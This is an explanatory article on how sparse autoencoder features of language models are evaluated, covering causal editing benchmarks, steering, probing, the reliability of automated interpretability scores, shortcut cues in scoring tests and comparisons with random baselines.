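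Labels also describe only the kind of text they came with. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature whose explanation was "mentions of living rooms". It identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 when the test sentences were translated into French. When they tried translations of the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. "The English phrase 'living room'" would have been a more accurate name, but no test on English text could have revealed the difference.

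### Changing one fact and keeping the others

A probe shows that information is present in a feature, but not that changing the feature will change what the model does. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of whether it does, using cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each entity has several known attributes, such as a city's country, continent and language.

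Suppose a researcher has identified the features for a city's continent. The test then works as follows:

1. The model reads "Tokyo is a large city", and the researcher records the strengths of the continent features at "Tokyo".
2. The model reads "Paris is in the continent of". At "Paris", the researcher replaces the strengths of those features with the ones from Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia".
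3. The researcher makes the same replacement while the model reads "People in Paris speak". The model should still answer "French".

The Cause score is the share of edits that change the intended attribute to the new value. The Isolation score is the share that leave another attribute unchanged, averaged over the other attributes. The overall score is the average of the two. If 70% of edits change the continent correctly, 90% leave the language unchanged and 50% leave the country unchanged, both scores are 0.7. Edits with no effect score 0 for Cause but can score 1 for Isolation, so the overall score can be near 0.5 even when every edit fails.

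Huang and colleagues compared several methods on Llama 2 7B. The table shows the overall scores for entities and prompts not used in training. The last method in the table learns directions from examples of what an edit should change and what it should leave the same.

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal component analysis | 39.5% | 39.1% |
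| SAE | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Supervised probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Multi-task distributed alignment search | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The SAE did about as well as the supervised probe on new entities, but the method trained on examples of the edits was clearly better. This is an early result for SAEs, from a ReLU SAE with 16,384 features. The researchers chose features with a classifier, which may not find the ones that best control the output. SAEBench instead selects the features to replace by training for high Cause and Isolation scores. On SAEBench's version of the task, a supervised method reached 0.87.

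A perfect score may be impossible for some attributes. All five supervised methods had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude. Huang and colleagues conclude that changing one attribute in such a pair may unavoidably change the other in Llama 2. An SAE that fails to separate the same pair may therefore be representing the model correctly.

### Why a successful edit can mislead

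Suppose replacing a feature's strength on Paris with its strength on Tokyo makes the model place Paris in Asia and changes nothing else. This shows that the feature can control the answer, but the unedited model may find the continent in another way, as in the three-number example from Lamsiyah and colleagues. The feature's strength could differ between the two cities because of a component that has no effect on the output, while its decoder direction also includes a normally inactive component that affects it. The edit would then produce "Asia" through the normally inactive component.

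RAVEL reduces the risk of unrealistic edits by using feature strengths from real text. But a place in Asia with French as its local language is still unusual, and the model may respond to it unusually. Choosing features by how well their edits work, as SAEBench does, also favors any feature that produces the desired effect, whatever its normal role.

For RAVEL, SAEBench does not add the SAE's reconstruction error back after an edit, because doing so often lowered the overall score by about 0.02. Part of the measured effect may therefore come from discarding what the SAE failed to reconstruct, such as remaining information about Paris.

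Lamsiyah and colleagues count an edit that has the predicted effect as moderate evidence of a feature's role in the model. Stronger evidence would also rule out reconstruction error and other routes to the same answer. One useful control is an equally large change in a different direction. Another is to encode and decode the activation without editing it, which shows how much damage reconstruction does by itself.

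Features can also predict a model's behavior without giving much control over it. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 1B and 4B multiple-choice questions from eight datasets. Classifiers that used feature strengths at the end of the prompt predicted wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.715. The researchers then excluded features that depended heavily on the correct option's letter, the prompt format, the answer order or the topic, and selected 55 of the rest for editing.

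Of 41,280 edits to the tokens of the questions and answer options, 35 turned a wrong answer into a right one and 36 turned a right answer into a wrong one. The selected features corrected 0.189% of wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for random active features, so they had some influence. But the direction of their effects varied with prompt format and answer order. Features chosen by an existing method for detecting errors shifted the model's preference between answers more than ten times as much, but did not detectably increase corrections, and 95.5% of them failed the test for dependence on format or topic.

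### Do interpretable features steer better?

If interpretability made features easier to use, SAEs with higher interpretability scores should also steer models better. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, published in October 2025, reports a test of this with 90 SAEs of five types and six levels of sparsity, trained on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B. The interpretability score was the one from SAEBench. For steering, the researchers raised the strength of 100 features in each SAE, and a language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 on three questions: whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and whether it was fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the ratings C, I and F:

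3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F).

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, and a single rating of 0 makes the whole score 0.

For every pair of SAEs, the researchers checked whether the more interpretable one also steered better. Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs on which the two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree, was 0.298. The rankings therefore agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% if they were unrelated. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and close to zero among the least sparse. It was negative among gated SAEs, although that could be due to chance.

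Many features steer poorly, so the researchers then selected features by how much they affect the model's confidence. They defined confidence using the k most likely next tokens:

C_k = −(1/k) Σ log p_j,

where p_j is the probability of each token. They raised one feature at a time and preferred those that changed C_k most in either direction. Selection raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma 2 2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 in Qwen and from 0.142 to 0.289 in Gemma 2 9B. All of these scores are still low on a scale that goes up to 2.

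After selection, the link with interpretability disappeared, and the correlation was near zero, as mentioned earlier. The paper presents this as evidence that interpretability is irrelevant, or even harmful, among the features that steer best. But the correlation doesn't quite support that conclusion, because it uses the percentage improvement in each SAE's steering score rather than the score after selection. Suppose selection raises one SAE's score from 0.10 to 0.30 and another's from 0.20 to 0.40. The second steers better both before and after selection, but it improves by only 100%, while the first improves by 200%. If the second is also more interpretable, interpretability is associated with better steering but a smaller percentage improvement.

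The interpretability score is also an average over the whole SAE, not a score for the selected features. The study gives good evidence that an SAE's interpretability score is a weak guide to how well it steers, but testing whether the clearest features are also the best for steering would require comparing individual features.

### Do SAEs improve classifiers?

Kantamneni and colleagues examined another practical use, detecting whether a text has some property. They collected 113 classification tasks, from recognizing front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another, and trained probes on up to 128 SAE features. They compared these probes with five standard methods, including logistic regression, applied to the original activations. They expected SAEs to help most in difficult conditions, because a probe that starts from meaningful features should need fewer examples.

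The evaluation simulated someone who tries every available method, picks the one that does best on validation data and applies it to new text. With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE probe was picked for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. SAE probes also brought no average improvement when there were few examples or one class was rare. An SAE probe did no better than logistic regression when some labels were incorrect, and it often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. The "living room" feature explains one of those failures.

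SAEs appeared much more useful when the competing method was weaker. SAE probes that used every token of a text beat ordinary probes that used only the last token on 19.6% of tasks. When the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%. The competing method also matters in SAEBench's sparse probing results, where a single SAE feature easily outperforms a single number from the residual stream. This shows that the feature isolates concepts better, but someone who only wants an accurate classifier can use all the numbers at once.

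Direct methods can also be better for steering. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a comparison of two ways to make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. Adding the average difference between activations for two languages scored 84.5, while a similar method using SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the gap may not come entirely from the SAE. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with an ordinary probe when the property to detect is already known, and see a stronger case for SAEs when exploring many possible concepts.

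Kantamneni and colleagues give an example of such exploration. One SAE feature responded to ungrammatical sentences, but it was also active on many sentences that a well-known dataset labels as grammatical, most of which turned out to be ungrammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, the majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, the feature was more accurate than logistic regression trained on the original labels. The researchers later found that logistic regression could also have led them to the labelling errors, but they had first noticed the errors through the SAE feature.

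## How far scores depend on the way they are produced

Two teams can score the same feature with the same method and get different results if they test it on different passages or use different explainers. A score can also be repeatable and still reflect something other than the explanation. Two studies from 2026 examined these problems. One repeated the tests under different conditions, and the other looked for ways to pass them without reading the explanation.

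### Reliability and validity

A score is reliable if scoring the same feature again gives about the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, attributes unreliability to random errors and invalidity to systematic ones.

A score can be reliable without being valid. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active only on pets. Suppose researchers score explanations by recall, the share of activating inputs that fit the explanation. "Pets" gets a perfect score, but so does "animals", because every pet is an animal. Repeating the test would give the same scores, but they can't distinguish the correct explanation from one that is too broad.

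Validity therefore needs separate evidence. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists several kinds, including evidence that a test covers everything it is supposed to measure, that its scores agree with an outside standard, and that they are unrelated to things that should not matter. Autointerpretability scores could be compared with human judgment as the outside standard, and they should be unrelated to the number of marked tokens in a passage.

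Reliability has to come first because a score that changes at random cannot track anything else. *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires* states that a score's correlation with whatever it is meant to predict can't exceed the square root of its reliability, which runs from 0 to 1. For example, a score with a reliability of 0.25 can correlate at most 0.5 with human judgments.

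### Repeating the tests under different conditions

Van der Ben and colleagues measured reliability in a study published in July 2026. They used BatchTopK SAEs for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model, and aimed for about 250 features in each experiment. Google's Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout and normally also the explainer. They varied one part of the procedure at a time:

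- **Corpus:** the passages came from the Pile (the mixed collection of text used to train the SAEs), from C4 (cleaned web pages), from Wikipedia or from computer code on GitHub.
- **Draw:** for each feature, they made five random selections of ten passages from the 100 that activated it most strongly, and had the explainer write a new explanation each time.
- **Explainer:** either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini wrote the explanation.
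- **Paraphrase:** Gemini Flash reworded each explanation three times without changing its meaning.

Each time, the researchers computed simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores. In a separate experiment, they kept the procedure the same and compared BatchTopK, Matryoshka and ReLU SAEs.

### The intraclass correlation

To measure reliability, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

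ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features).

The variance within features is how much one feature's score changes when someone repeats the test. If it is small compared with the differences between features, the ICC is close to 1. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor, values from 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, and higher values good.

Suppose three features each get a simulation score in two draws. The table shows three ways this could turn out.

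| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C | Average of each draw | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes | 0.8, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Reshuffled | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.33 |
| All lower by 0.6 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5, −0.1 | 0.2, −0.4 | 0.5, −0.1 | 0 |

With two draws, the usual estimate of the ICC is (B − W) / (B + W), where B is twice the variance of the features' average scores and W is the average variance within a feature. In the second row, the features average 0.5, 0.65 and 0.35, so B is 2 × 0.0225 = 0.045. The variances within the features are 0.18, 0.045 and 0.045, so W is 0.09 and the ICC is −0.045 / 0.135 = −0.33. The estimate is negative when W exceeds B, which means that scores vary more within features than the spread of the features' averages would suggest.

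In the third row, the features keep their order and the gaps between them, but the ICC is 0. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, warn that this version of the ICC is misleading when a whole set of measurements shifts together. They recommend also computing a version that ignores such shifts, which would be 1 here.

### Which choices changed the scores

The table shows the ICCs, with Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

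| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Simulation scores hardly changed when the explanation was reworded, but their ICC across draws was about zero. For example, the explainer described one feature in Pythia-160M in nearly the same words in all five draws, as algebraic equations and variable assignments. The feature's simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the test passages, not the explanations, caused the differences. Comparing explanations therefore can't replace repeating the test.

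Part of the instability across draws came from a shift like the one in the third row of the example. Average simulation scores in the five draws ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 on Pythia-160M and from −0.13 to 0.46 on Apertus-8B. The third draw had the highest average and the fifth the lowest in both models, even though the models have different features. Something about each draw apparently raised or lowered most scores together, but the cause is unclear.

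Detection was the most reliable score overall, with ICCs of 0.75 and 0.85 across explainers, but it was unreliable across draws, perhaps partly because the test was small. The scorer judged only ten positive and ten negative passages per feature, so one changed answer moved the score by 0.05. The standard deviation between features was also about 0.05, so one answer could move an average feature well up or down the ranking. Paulo and colleagues used ten times as many passages, which should give steadier scores.

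Fuzzing had poor reliability in every condition, but its average scores were mostly between 0.51 and 0.57, and guessing gives 0.5. If nearly all features score close to chance, there are few real differences between them for the ICC to detect. Fuzzing works much better in other implementations, including one described below with an average score of 0.84, so these results may not apply to every version of the test.

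Van der Ben and colleagues then estimated how much each choice contributed to the variance in scores. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the draw accounted for 50%, the corpus for 38% and the type of SAE for 2%. The type of SAE had its largest share for detection on Apertus-8B, at 11% in the main text but 15% in the detailed results (confidence interval 9% to 23%). In every case, the choices about procedure together accounted for more of the variance than the type of SAE.

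The SAE types may still differ in interpretability when the share is small, because averaging over hundreds of features partly cancels random errors in individual features, though not shifts that affect all of them. On Pythia-160M, the average simulation scores of the three SAE types differed by at most 0.15, whereas two draws with the same SAE could differ by 0.65. Someone who tests each SAE on a single draw could easily mistake a chance difference between draws for a difference between SAEs.

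The percentages are approximate because van der Ben and colleagues did not test every combination of choices. They also studied only one layer of each model and used only one scorer.

### Stable averages and unstable rankings

The average score can stay the same while every feature's score changes, as in the second row of the example, because some features' gains offset others' losses. This matters to anyone who uses scores to select features, such as the ten clearest ones for steering.

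To test whether another run would produce a similar selection, van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring features from different runs. Their measure, which they call lift, is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, relative to the value expected from random lists. With 250 features, two random lists of ten share 0.4 features on average. A lift of 1 means the lists overlap no more than random ones would, and two identical lists would have a lift of 49.

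On Apertus-8B, the average detection score was 0.60 in all five draws, but the lift was 0.99, so the ten clearest features in one draw were no more likely than any others to be among the ten clearest in the next. Simulation had a lift of 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.97 on Apertus-8B. A shift that affected all features equally would not change which ten were clearest, so such shifts alone can't explain the low ICCs for simulation.

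A good ICC doesn't guarantee that the same features are selected each time. Detection scores agreed well between the two explainers, but their top tens shared only one feature on Pythia-160M (a lift of 2.6) and three on Apertus-8B (a lift of 6.1). With 21 possible detection scores and about 250 features, many features must tie, so which ones make the top ten is partly arbitrary. By contrast, rewording the explanations left about nine of the top ten features in place.

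### Specialized features

Low reliability across draws is always a problem because the choice of draw is arbitrary, but low reliability across corpora may reflect a real property of the feature. The principle from Lamsiyah and colleagues that a test should fit the feature's description applies here too, since an explanation such as "disease names in medical articles" does not cover the feature's behavior on computer code.

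Van der Ben and colleagues found a feature in Pythia-160M whose explanation changed with the corpus. The explainer described it as responding to bacteria, infections or diseases on the Pile, C4 and Wikipedia, but to computer viruses on GitHub. The simulation scores were all fairly high, between 0.69 and 0.88, so the feature may represent a broader concept of viruses or infection that no single corpus reveals.

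Another feature scored 0.81 on the Pile with an explanation about products, services and technical processes. On Wikipedia, the explanation was about disclosures and directives, and the score was 0.44. The feature may have several meanings, or the Wikipedia passages may have been a poor sample. Repeatedly drawing new passages from each corpus would help separate these possibilities. A specialized feature should keep scoring high on one corpus and low on the other, while random differences should change from draw to draw.

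Specialization is unlikely to explain all the disagreement between corpora. Van der Ben and colleagues report poor agreement even between the Pile and C4, which both contain general web text. The corpus also affected which features they could test. Of the features sampled from Pythia-160M, 258 were active on at least one passage from the Pile, but only 215 on any passage from Wikipedia.

### Passing a test without the explanation

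Repeating a test cannot reveal an error that is the same every time. If the test passages always contain cues that give away the answers, scores can be perfectly reliable without measuring the quality of the explanation. In a preprint dated December 1, 2026, Chen looked for such cues, mainly in fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features and their explanations.

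Neuronpedia's software can mark more tokens in passages that do not activate a feature than in passages that do, so anyone can tell the two apart by counting marks, without knowing what the feature means. Suppose a feature for lighthouses has strengths of 0, 1, 8, 2 and 0 on the words of "the old lighthouse keeper slept". The software marks tokens whose strength is at least 30% of the highest in the passage. The threshold here is 2.4, so it marks only "lighthouse". In a passage that does not activate the feature, it marks as many tokens as the average number with a strength above zero in the passages that do, rounded up. If all of those passages resemble this one, that number is three, so "Stir the butter until soft" gets three marks.

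Chen tested this shortcut on 1,001 stored runs for 500 features of an SAE for GPT-2. The negatives had 3.6 marks on average and the positives 1.9. Given the number of marks in the negatives, a simple rule classifies every passage with a different number as positive. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given the explanations. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the published code.

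Being told the number of marks is a large advantage, so Chen also tried a rule that uses only the unlabeled passages in a run and assumes that those with the most marks are negative. It scored 0.905, and on 500 new features it scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. The result was inconclusive on 27 runs for Gemma 2 2B.

Other tests contain different cues:

- **Position of the strongest token:** in Neuronpedia's 17-token passages for GPT-2, the feature is most active on the middle token 91% of the time. Predicting activity on that token alone gives a simulation score of 0.73.
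- **Fixed marks:** the current version of delphi, the open-source software from Paulo and colleagues, always marks the same position in negative passages. In passages that Chen built with a copy of its method, a rule based on that position had a balanced accuracy of 0.978.
- **Differences between whole passages:** OpenAI's simulation tests mix passages that strongly activate a neuron with random ones. Someone who knew only the average activation of each passage would score 0.288 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's token-by-token predictions.

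The last cue works because simulation scores combine all tokens into one correlation. Suppose a feature's strengths are 0, 0, 8, 4 and 0 in one passage and zero throughout another of equal length. Predicting 1 for every token in the first passage and 0 for every token in the second gives a correlation of 0.47, even though the predictions don't distinguish between tokens within a passage. An explanation can deserve credit for identifying the right passage, but the total score doesn't separate that credit from credit for identifying the right tokens.

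### Whether the cues change the conclusions

A test can contain a cue that language models do not use. Chen checked the two main scorers in the stored GPT-2 runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, on positive passages where a cue pointed to the wrong answer. Neither model was less likely to accept a positive passage that had as many marks as the negatives. Gemini was 24 percentage points less likely to accept one whose middle token was unmarked, which suggests that it may have used position. This drop could also occur if passages with an unusual peak are harder to judge, but Llama's acceptance rate fell by only 4 points, which could be due to chance.

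Chen then removed the cues by giving each negative passage the same pattern of marks as a positive one. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, about chance, but the score from a locally run copy of Llama fell by only 0.001, so Llama probably wasn't using the marks as a shortcut. The original test could not have shown this, because a scorer that ignored the explanation could have done as well or better.

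For simulation, Chen used Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers, and built new tests from 64-token passages of web text. A feature's strongest token could be anywhere in these passages, so always choosing the middle token scored only 0.003. Jev scored 0.331 on average across 49 features with the real explanations, and 0.013 with explanations from other features. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller open model, scored 0.194 with the real explanations and 0.019 with the others. Explanations can therefore contain useful information about features, even if the usual scores aren't evidence of this.

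Jev's average was higher on Neuronpedia's passages, at 0.478. A follow-up experiment linked the difference to the passages' shorter length, not to the position of the strongest token. The same explanations can therefore get quite different scores on passages of 17 and 64 tokens.

Chen concludes that the level of a score is weak evidence about the explanation, but does not claim that published rankings are wrong. Jev's scores on the two kinds of passages ranked the 49 features similarly, with a correlation of 0.73. In a control experiment, a cue that Chen deliberately added raised the scores but hardly changed the ranking, so it is unknown whether the test would have detected a cue that did reorder features.

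Paulo and colleagues reported that an SAE with 131,000 features scored 0.03 higher on fuzzing than one with 16,000. Removing the cues changed the gap between these SAEs by only 0.004. But this is weak support for the published ranking, because with Chen's copy of Llama the smaller SAE scored slightly higher even before the cues were removed.

### Remedies for random and systematic errors

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating a test with several random draws before using its scores to compare SAEs. They suggest an ICC of at least 0.5 and a lift of at least 2 as minimum requirements. They also ask researchers to report:

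- the name, size and subject matter of the corpus
- the number of activating passages and how they were selected
- the number of independent draws
- the explainer's name and version
- at least one measure of stability

The scorer's name and version belong on this list too, since earlier work found that weaker scorers give lower detection and fuzzing scores.

Averaging over draws can improve reliability, but how much it helps depends on the starting point. If one draw has reliability R, the Spearman-Brown formula from test theory predicts that the average of m draws has reliability

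mR / (1 + (m − 1)R).

For detection on Pythia-160M, where R is 0.18, averaging five draws should raise reliability to 0.52. On Apertus-8B, where R is 0.07, it should raise reliability to only 0.28, and reaching 0.5 would take about 13 draws. The formula predicts no improvement from averaging for simulation, whose estimated reliability across draws was zero or below. Simulation would need a better test before averaging could help, perhaps one with more passages per draw.

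Systematic errors need different remedies. One is to match the marks, as Chen did. Let D be the largest difference between how often any set of mark patterns occurs in positives and how often it occurs in negatives. The best rule that looks only at marks has a balanced accuracy of ½(1 + D). When 90% of positives and 10% of negatives have a single mark, D is at least 0.8, so such a rule can reach at least 0.9. Matching the marks makes D zero, which limits such a rule to 0.5. In the lighthouse example, matching would give the sentence about butter one mark instead of three.

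Researchers can remove the position cue by cutting passages so that the strongest token appears at a random place. They also need to keep the special marker that normally starts a text. When Chen recomputed strengths for short GPT-2 passages, their median correlation with Neuronpedia's values was 0.98 with the marker and 0.08 without it. For simulation, Chen recommends reporting how well the predictions match the differences between tokens within each passage, separately from the total score.

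Some cues may go unnoticed, so Chen also recommends comparing every score with the best rule that ignores the explanation. A score counts as evidence about the explanation only if the real explanation beats that rule and a shuffled explanation (one taken from another feature) does not. By this standard, a fuzzing score of 0.84 on the original GPT-2 passages fails, because counting marks scores 0.97. The same score would pass on passages with matched marks if no other rule came close and shuffled explanations scored near 0.5.

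However, shuffled explanations are easy to outscore. For the pet neuron, "animals" would score higher than an explanation about tax law, so researchers still need difficult negatives or a comparison with the explanation "pets". Testing both explanations on the same passages prevents one from scoring higher because it happened to get easier passages.

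## Comparisons with random features and with known ones

Chen's shuffled explanations test whether a score depends on the explanation, and a null test checks whether it depends on what the SAE has learned. In a null test, researchers build an SAE that has little or no chance of learning the model's concepts and score it like any other. If this SAE scores 0.88 and an ordinary one scores 0.90, the ordinary SAE's score is poor evidence that it found the model's concepts, though it may have.

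Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish between randomizing parts of the SAE and randomizing the language model. The first tests how much the score depends on the SAE's training, and the second tests whether it depends on the language model having learned anything. Researchers can also train SAEs on synthetic data built from known directions and compare the learned dictionary with those directions.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

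Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

| Baseline | Random part | What training can change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | Decoder directions | Encoder weights and thresholds |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Decoder directions at the start | Encoder weights, thresholds and, within a limit, decoder directions |
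| Frozen encoder | Encoder weights | Thresholds and decoder directions |

In the soft-frozen baseline, every decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. If a training step moves a direction too far, the software pulls it back to the limit.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, SAEs with 73,728 features and 500 million tokens of web text. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds. Sparse probing used the single best feature for each concept, and the causal editing score comes from RAVEL.

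| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

In the autointerpretability test, GPT-4o mini explained 200 features from each SAE and used each explanation to judge whether passages activated the feature, using 50 that did and 50 random ones that did not. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.87 or 0.88 (the paper gives both figures), and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. Many of the baselines' best features looked meaningful to the researchers, such as one for measurements and quantities and one for words about kindness.

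In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues compare trained SAEs with the best baseline on each measure. The baselines score 0.79 to the SAEs' 0.85 on explained variance, 0.87 to 0.90 on autointerpretability, 0.69 to 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 to 0.72 on causal editing. They conclude that these measures cannot show that an SAE has learned a meaningful set of features.

### How much the frozen baselines rule out

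No single baseline achieved all four of those results. The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the others from the soft-frozen one, which scored only 0.66 on probing. Korznikov and colleagues drew the frozen decoder's directions from a distribution that matched the spread of real activations, so the directions were not completely random. When they drew directions evenly from all possible ones instead, explained variance fell from 0.57 to 0.43 and probing from 0.69 to 0.67.

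The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, across two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B. With three seeds per SAE, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equal. Small differences may also be noise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) scored one SAE five times with different seeds and estimated that the scores from two single runs of SAEBench's one-feature probing test must be at least 0.035 apart to show a reliable difference.

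The editing results are informative only at layer 12 of Gemma. At the other two sites, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.53, and edits that do nothing can score about 0.5. One frozen-decoder SAE for Llama had clearly failed to train, since it explained none of the variance and its probing accuracy was exactly at chance. It still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. This is good evidence against relying on the editing score there, but it does little to show whether random directions are as useful as learned ones.

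The soft-frozen baseline can learn more than its name suggests. Suppose the model represents a concept with the direction t, and a feature starts in a random direction s at right angles to it. The feature can move to

0.8 s + 0.6 t,

which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its start and 0.6 to the concept. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and a random direction in that space typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 to a given concept. Training can therefore make a soft-frozen feature about 30 times as similar to the concept as it was at the start.

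Several features that each align only partly with a concept's unit direction t can represent the concept better together. If four unit-length features each have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to t, and their parts not along t are at right angles to one another, then activating each with a strength of 1 gives a sum of 2.4 t plus a leftover part of length 1.6. This sum has a cosine similarity of 0.83 to t.

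Korznikov and colleagues calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that any of the 73,728 random starting directions is close enough to reach a given concept's exact direction. This practically rules out a soft-frozen feature matching that direction exactly, but a feature could still point partly toward it.

Korznikov and colleagues' results suggest that small movements matter. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a component of at most 0.31 toward the concept, explained variance was 0.69 and the editing score was 0.68. With directions drawn in the same way but completely frozen, the figures were 0.43 and 0.56. Much of the soft-frozen baseline's success therefore depends on what it learned. They had chosen this baseline because ordinary SAEs also seem to improve mostly through small movements. One JumpReLU SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training, close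 to its final 0.86, while most of its directions were still close to where they started.

Sparse probing and autointerpretability depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Two of the three baselines train the encoder freely, so the baseline with a frozen encoder is the strictest test for these measures. It did worst on probing, and only about 30% of its features had autointerpretability scores above 0.7. Guessing would score 0.5 on probing, so the frozen encoder still achieved 62% of the trained SAE's improvement over chance.

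A random encoder can do this well because its inputs are the activations of a trained model. If Gemma represents sentiment with some direction, a few of 73,728 random directions will overlap with it by chance, and sparse probing picks the best one. The SAE therefore did not have to learn the concept, which was already in Gemma's activations.

A high score alone is therefore not enough to conclude that an SAE has learned the model's own directions. Ordinary SAEs may still have learned something, and Korznikov and colleagues say that they are criticizing how SAEs are evaluated rather than SAEs themselves. They advise developers of new SAEs to train all three baselines on the same data, use several seeds where possible, and report the gap between the SAE and the baselines separately for each measure. A large gap would be better evidence of learning than a high score. The autointerpretability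 test used only random negatives, so harder tests might widen the gap.

### SAEs trained on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the language model and trained the SAE normally. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions:

- the ordinary trained model
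- the model as it was before training
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same average size and spread as the trained ones
- a model randomized in the same way, except for the weights that turn tokens into vectors and the final activation into predictions
- a control in which the trained model receives new random noise for every token

The TopK SAEs were trained on 100 million tokens. They had 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions, with 32 features active on each token. Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 features per SAE and was scored on a fuzzing test. The trained and random models had similar scores, much closer to each other than to the score of the control, which was expected to perform at chance. Detection tests on several model sizes showed the same pattern. Training some of the SAEs on a billion tokens did not change the overall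 result.

Text contains structure that survives random weights. In an untrained model, the token "papers" still starts as the same vector every time, and the random layers transform it in the same way whenever the context is the same. An SAE can therefore find a direction for it. More generally, if the inputs are sparse sums of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying them by a random matrix W gives

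Wx = (WD)z.

The directions change from D to WD, but the sparse code z stays the same. The control removes this structure by giving "papers" a different vector each time it occurs.

Random networks may also create some of the structure themselves. Heap and colleagues passed sparse synthetic data and unstructured noise through small random networks. Before entering the network, the sparse data was much easier for SAEs to reconstruct than the noise, but SAEs reconstructed the two outputs about equally well at a given sparsity. The researchers do not say which explanation matters more in Pythia.

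The features of the random models were mostly simple. In the untrained model, one responded to "trainers" and another to "papers". A language model can easily explain such a feature and then recognize its token in new passages. Some explanations still failed to identify the token. A feature in layer 20 of a randomized model responded to "Stark" in names such as Starkville and Tony Stark, but its explanation described people or entities with authority.

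To measure how specific features were, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of each feature's strength across tokens:

H = −Σ p_t ln p_t,

where p_t is token t's share of the feature's total strength in the strongest passages. A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to 20 tokens has an entropy of ln 20, or about 3. In the trained models, entropy increased in later layers, as one would expect if features there represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, it stayed lower and showed no such increase.

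Individual features of the 6.9-billion-parameter model also showed the difference. In its random versions, features that responded to many tokens tended to have low autointerpretability scores, but in the trained version, some such features scored well. An average score does not distinguish them from features that respond to a single token.

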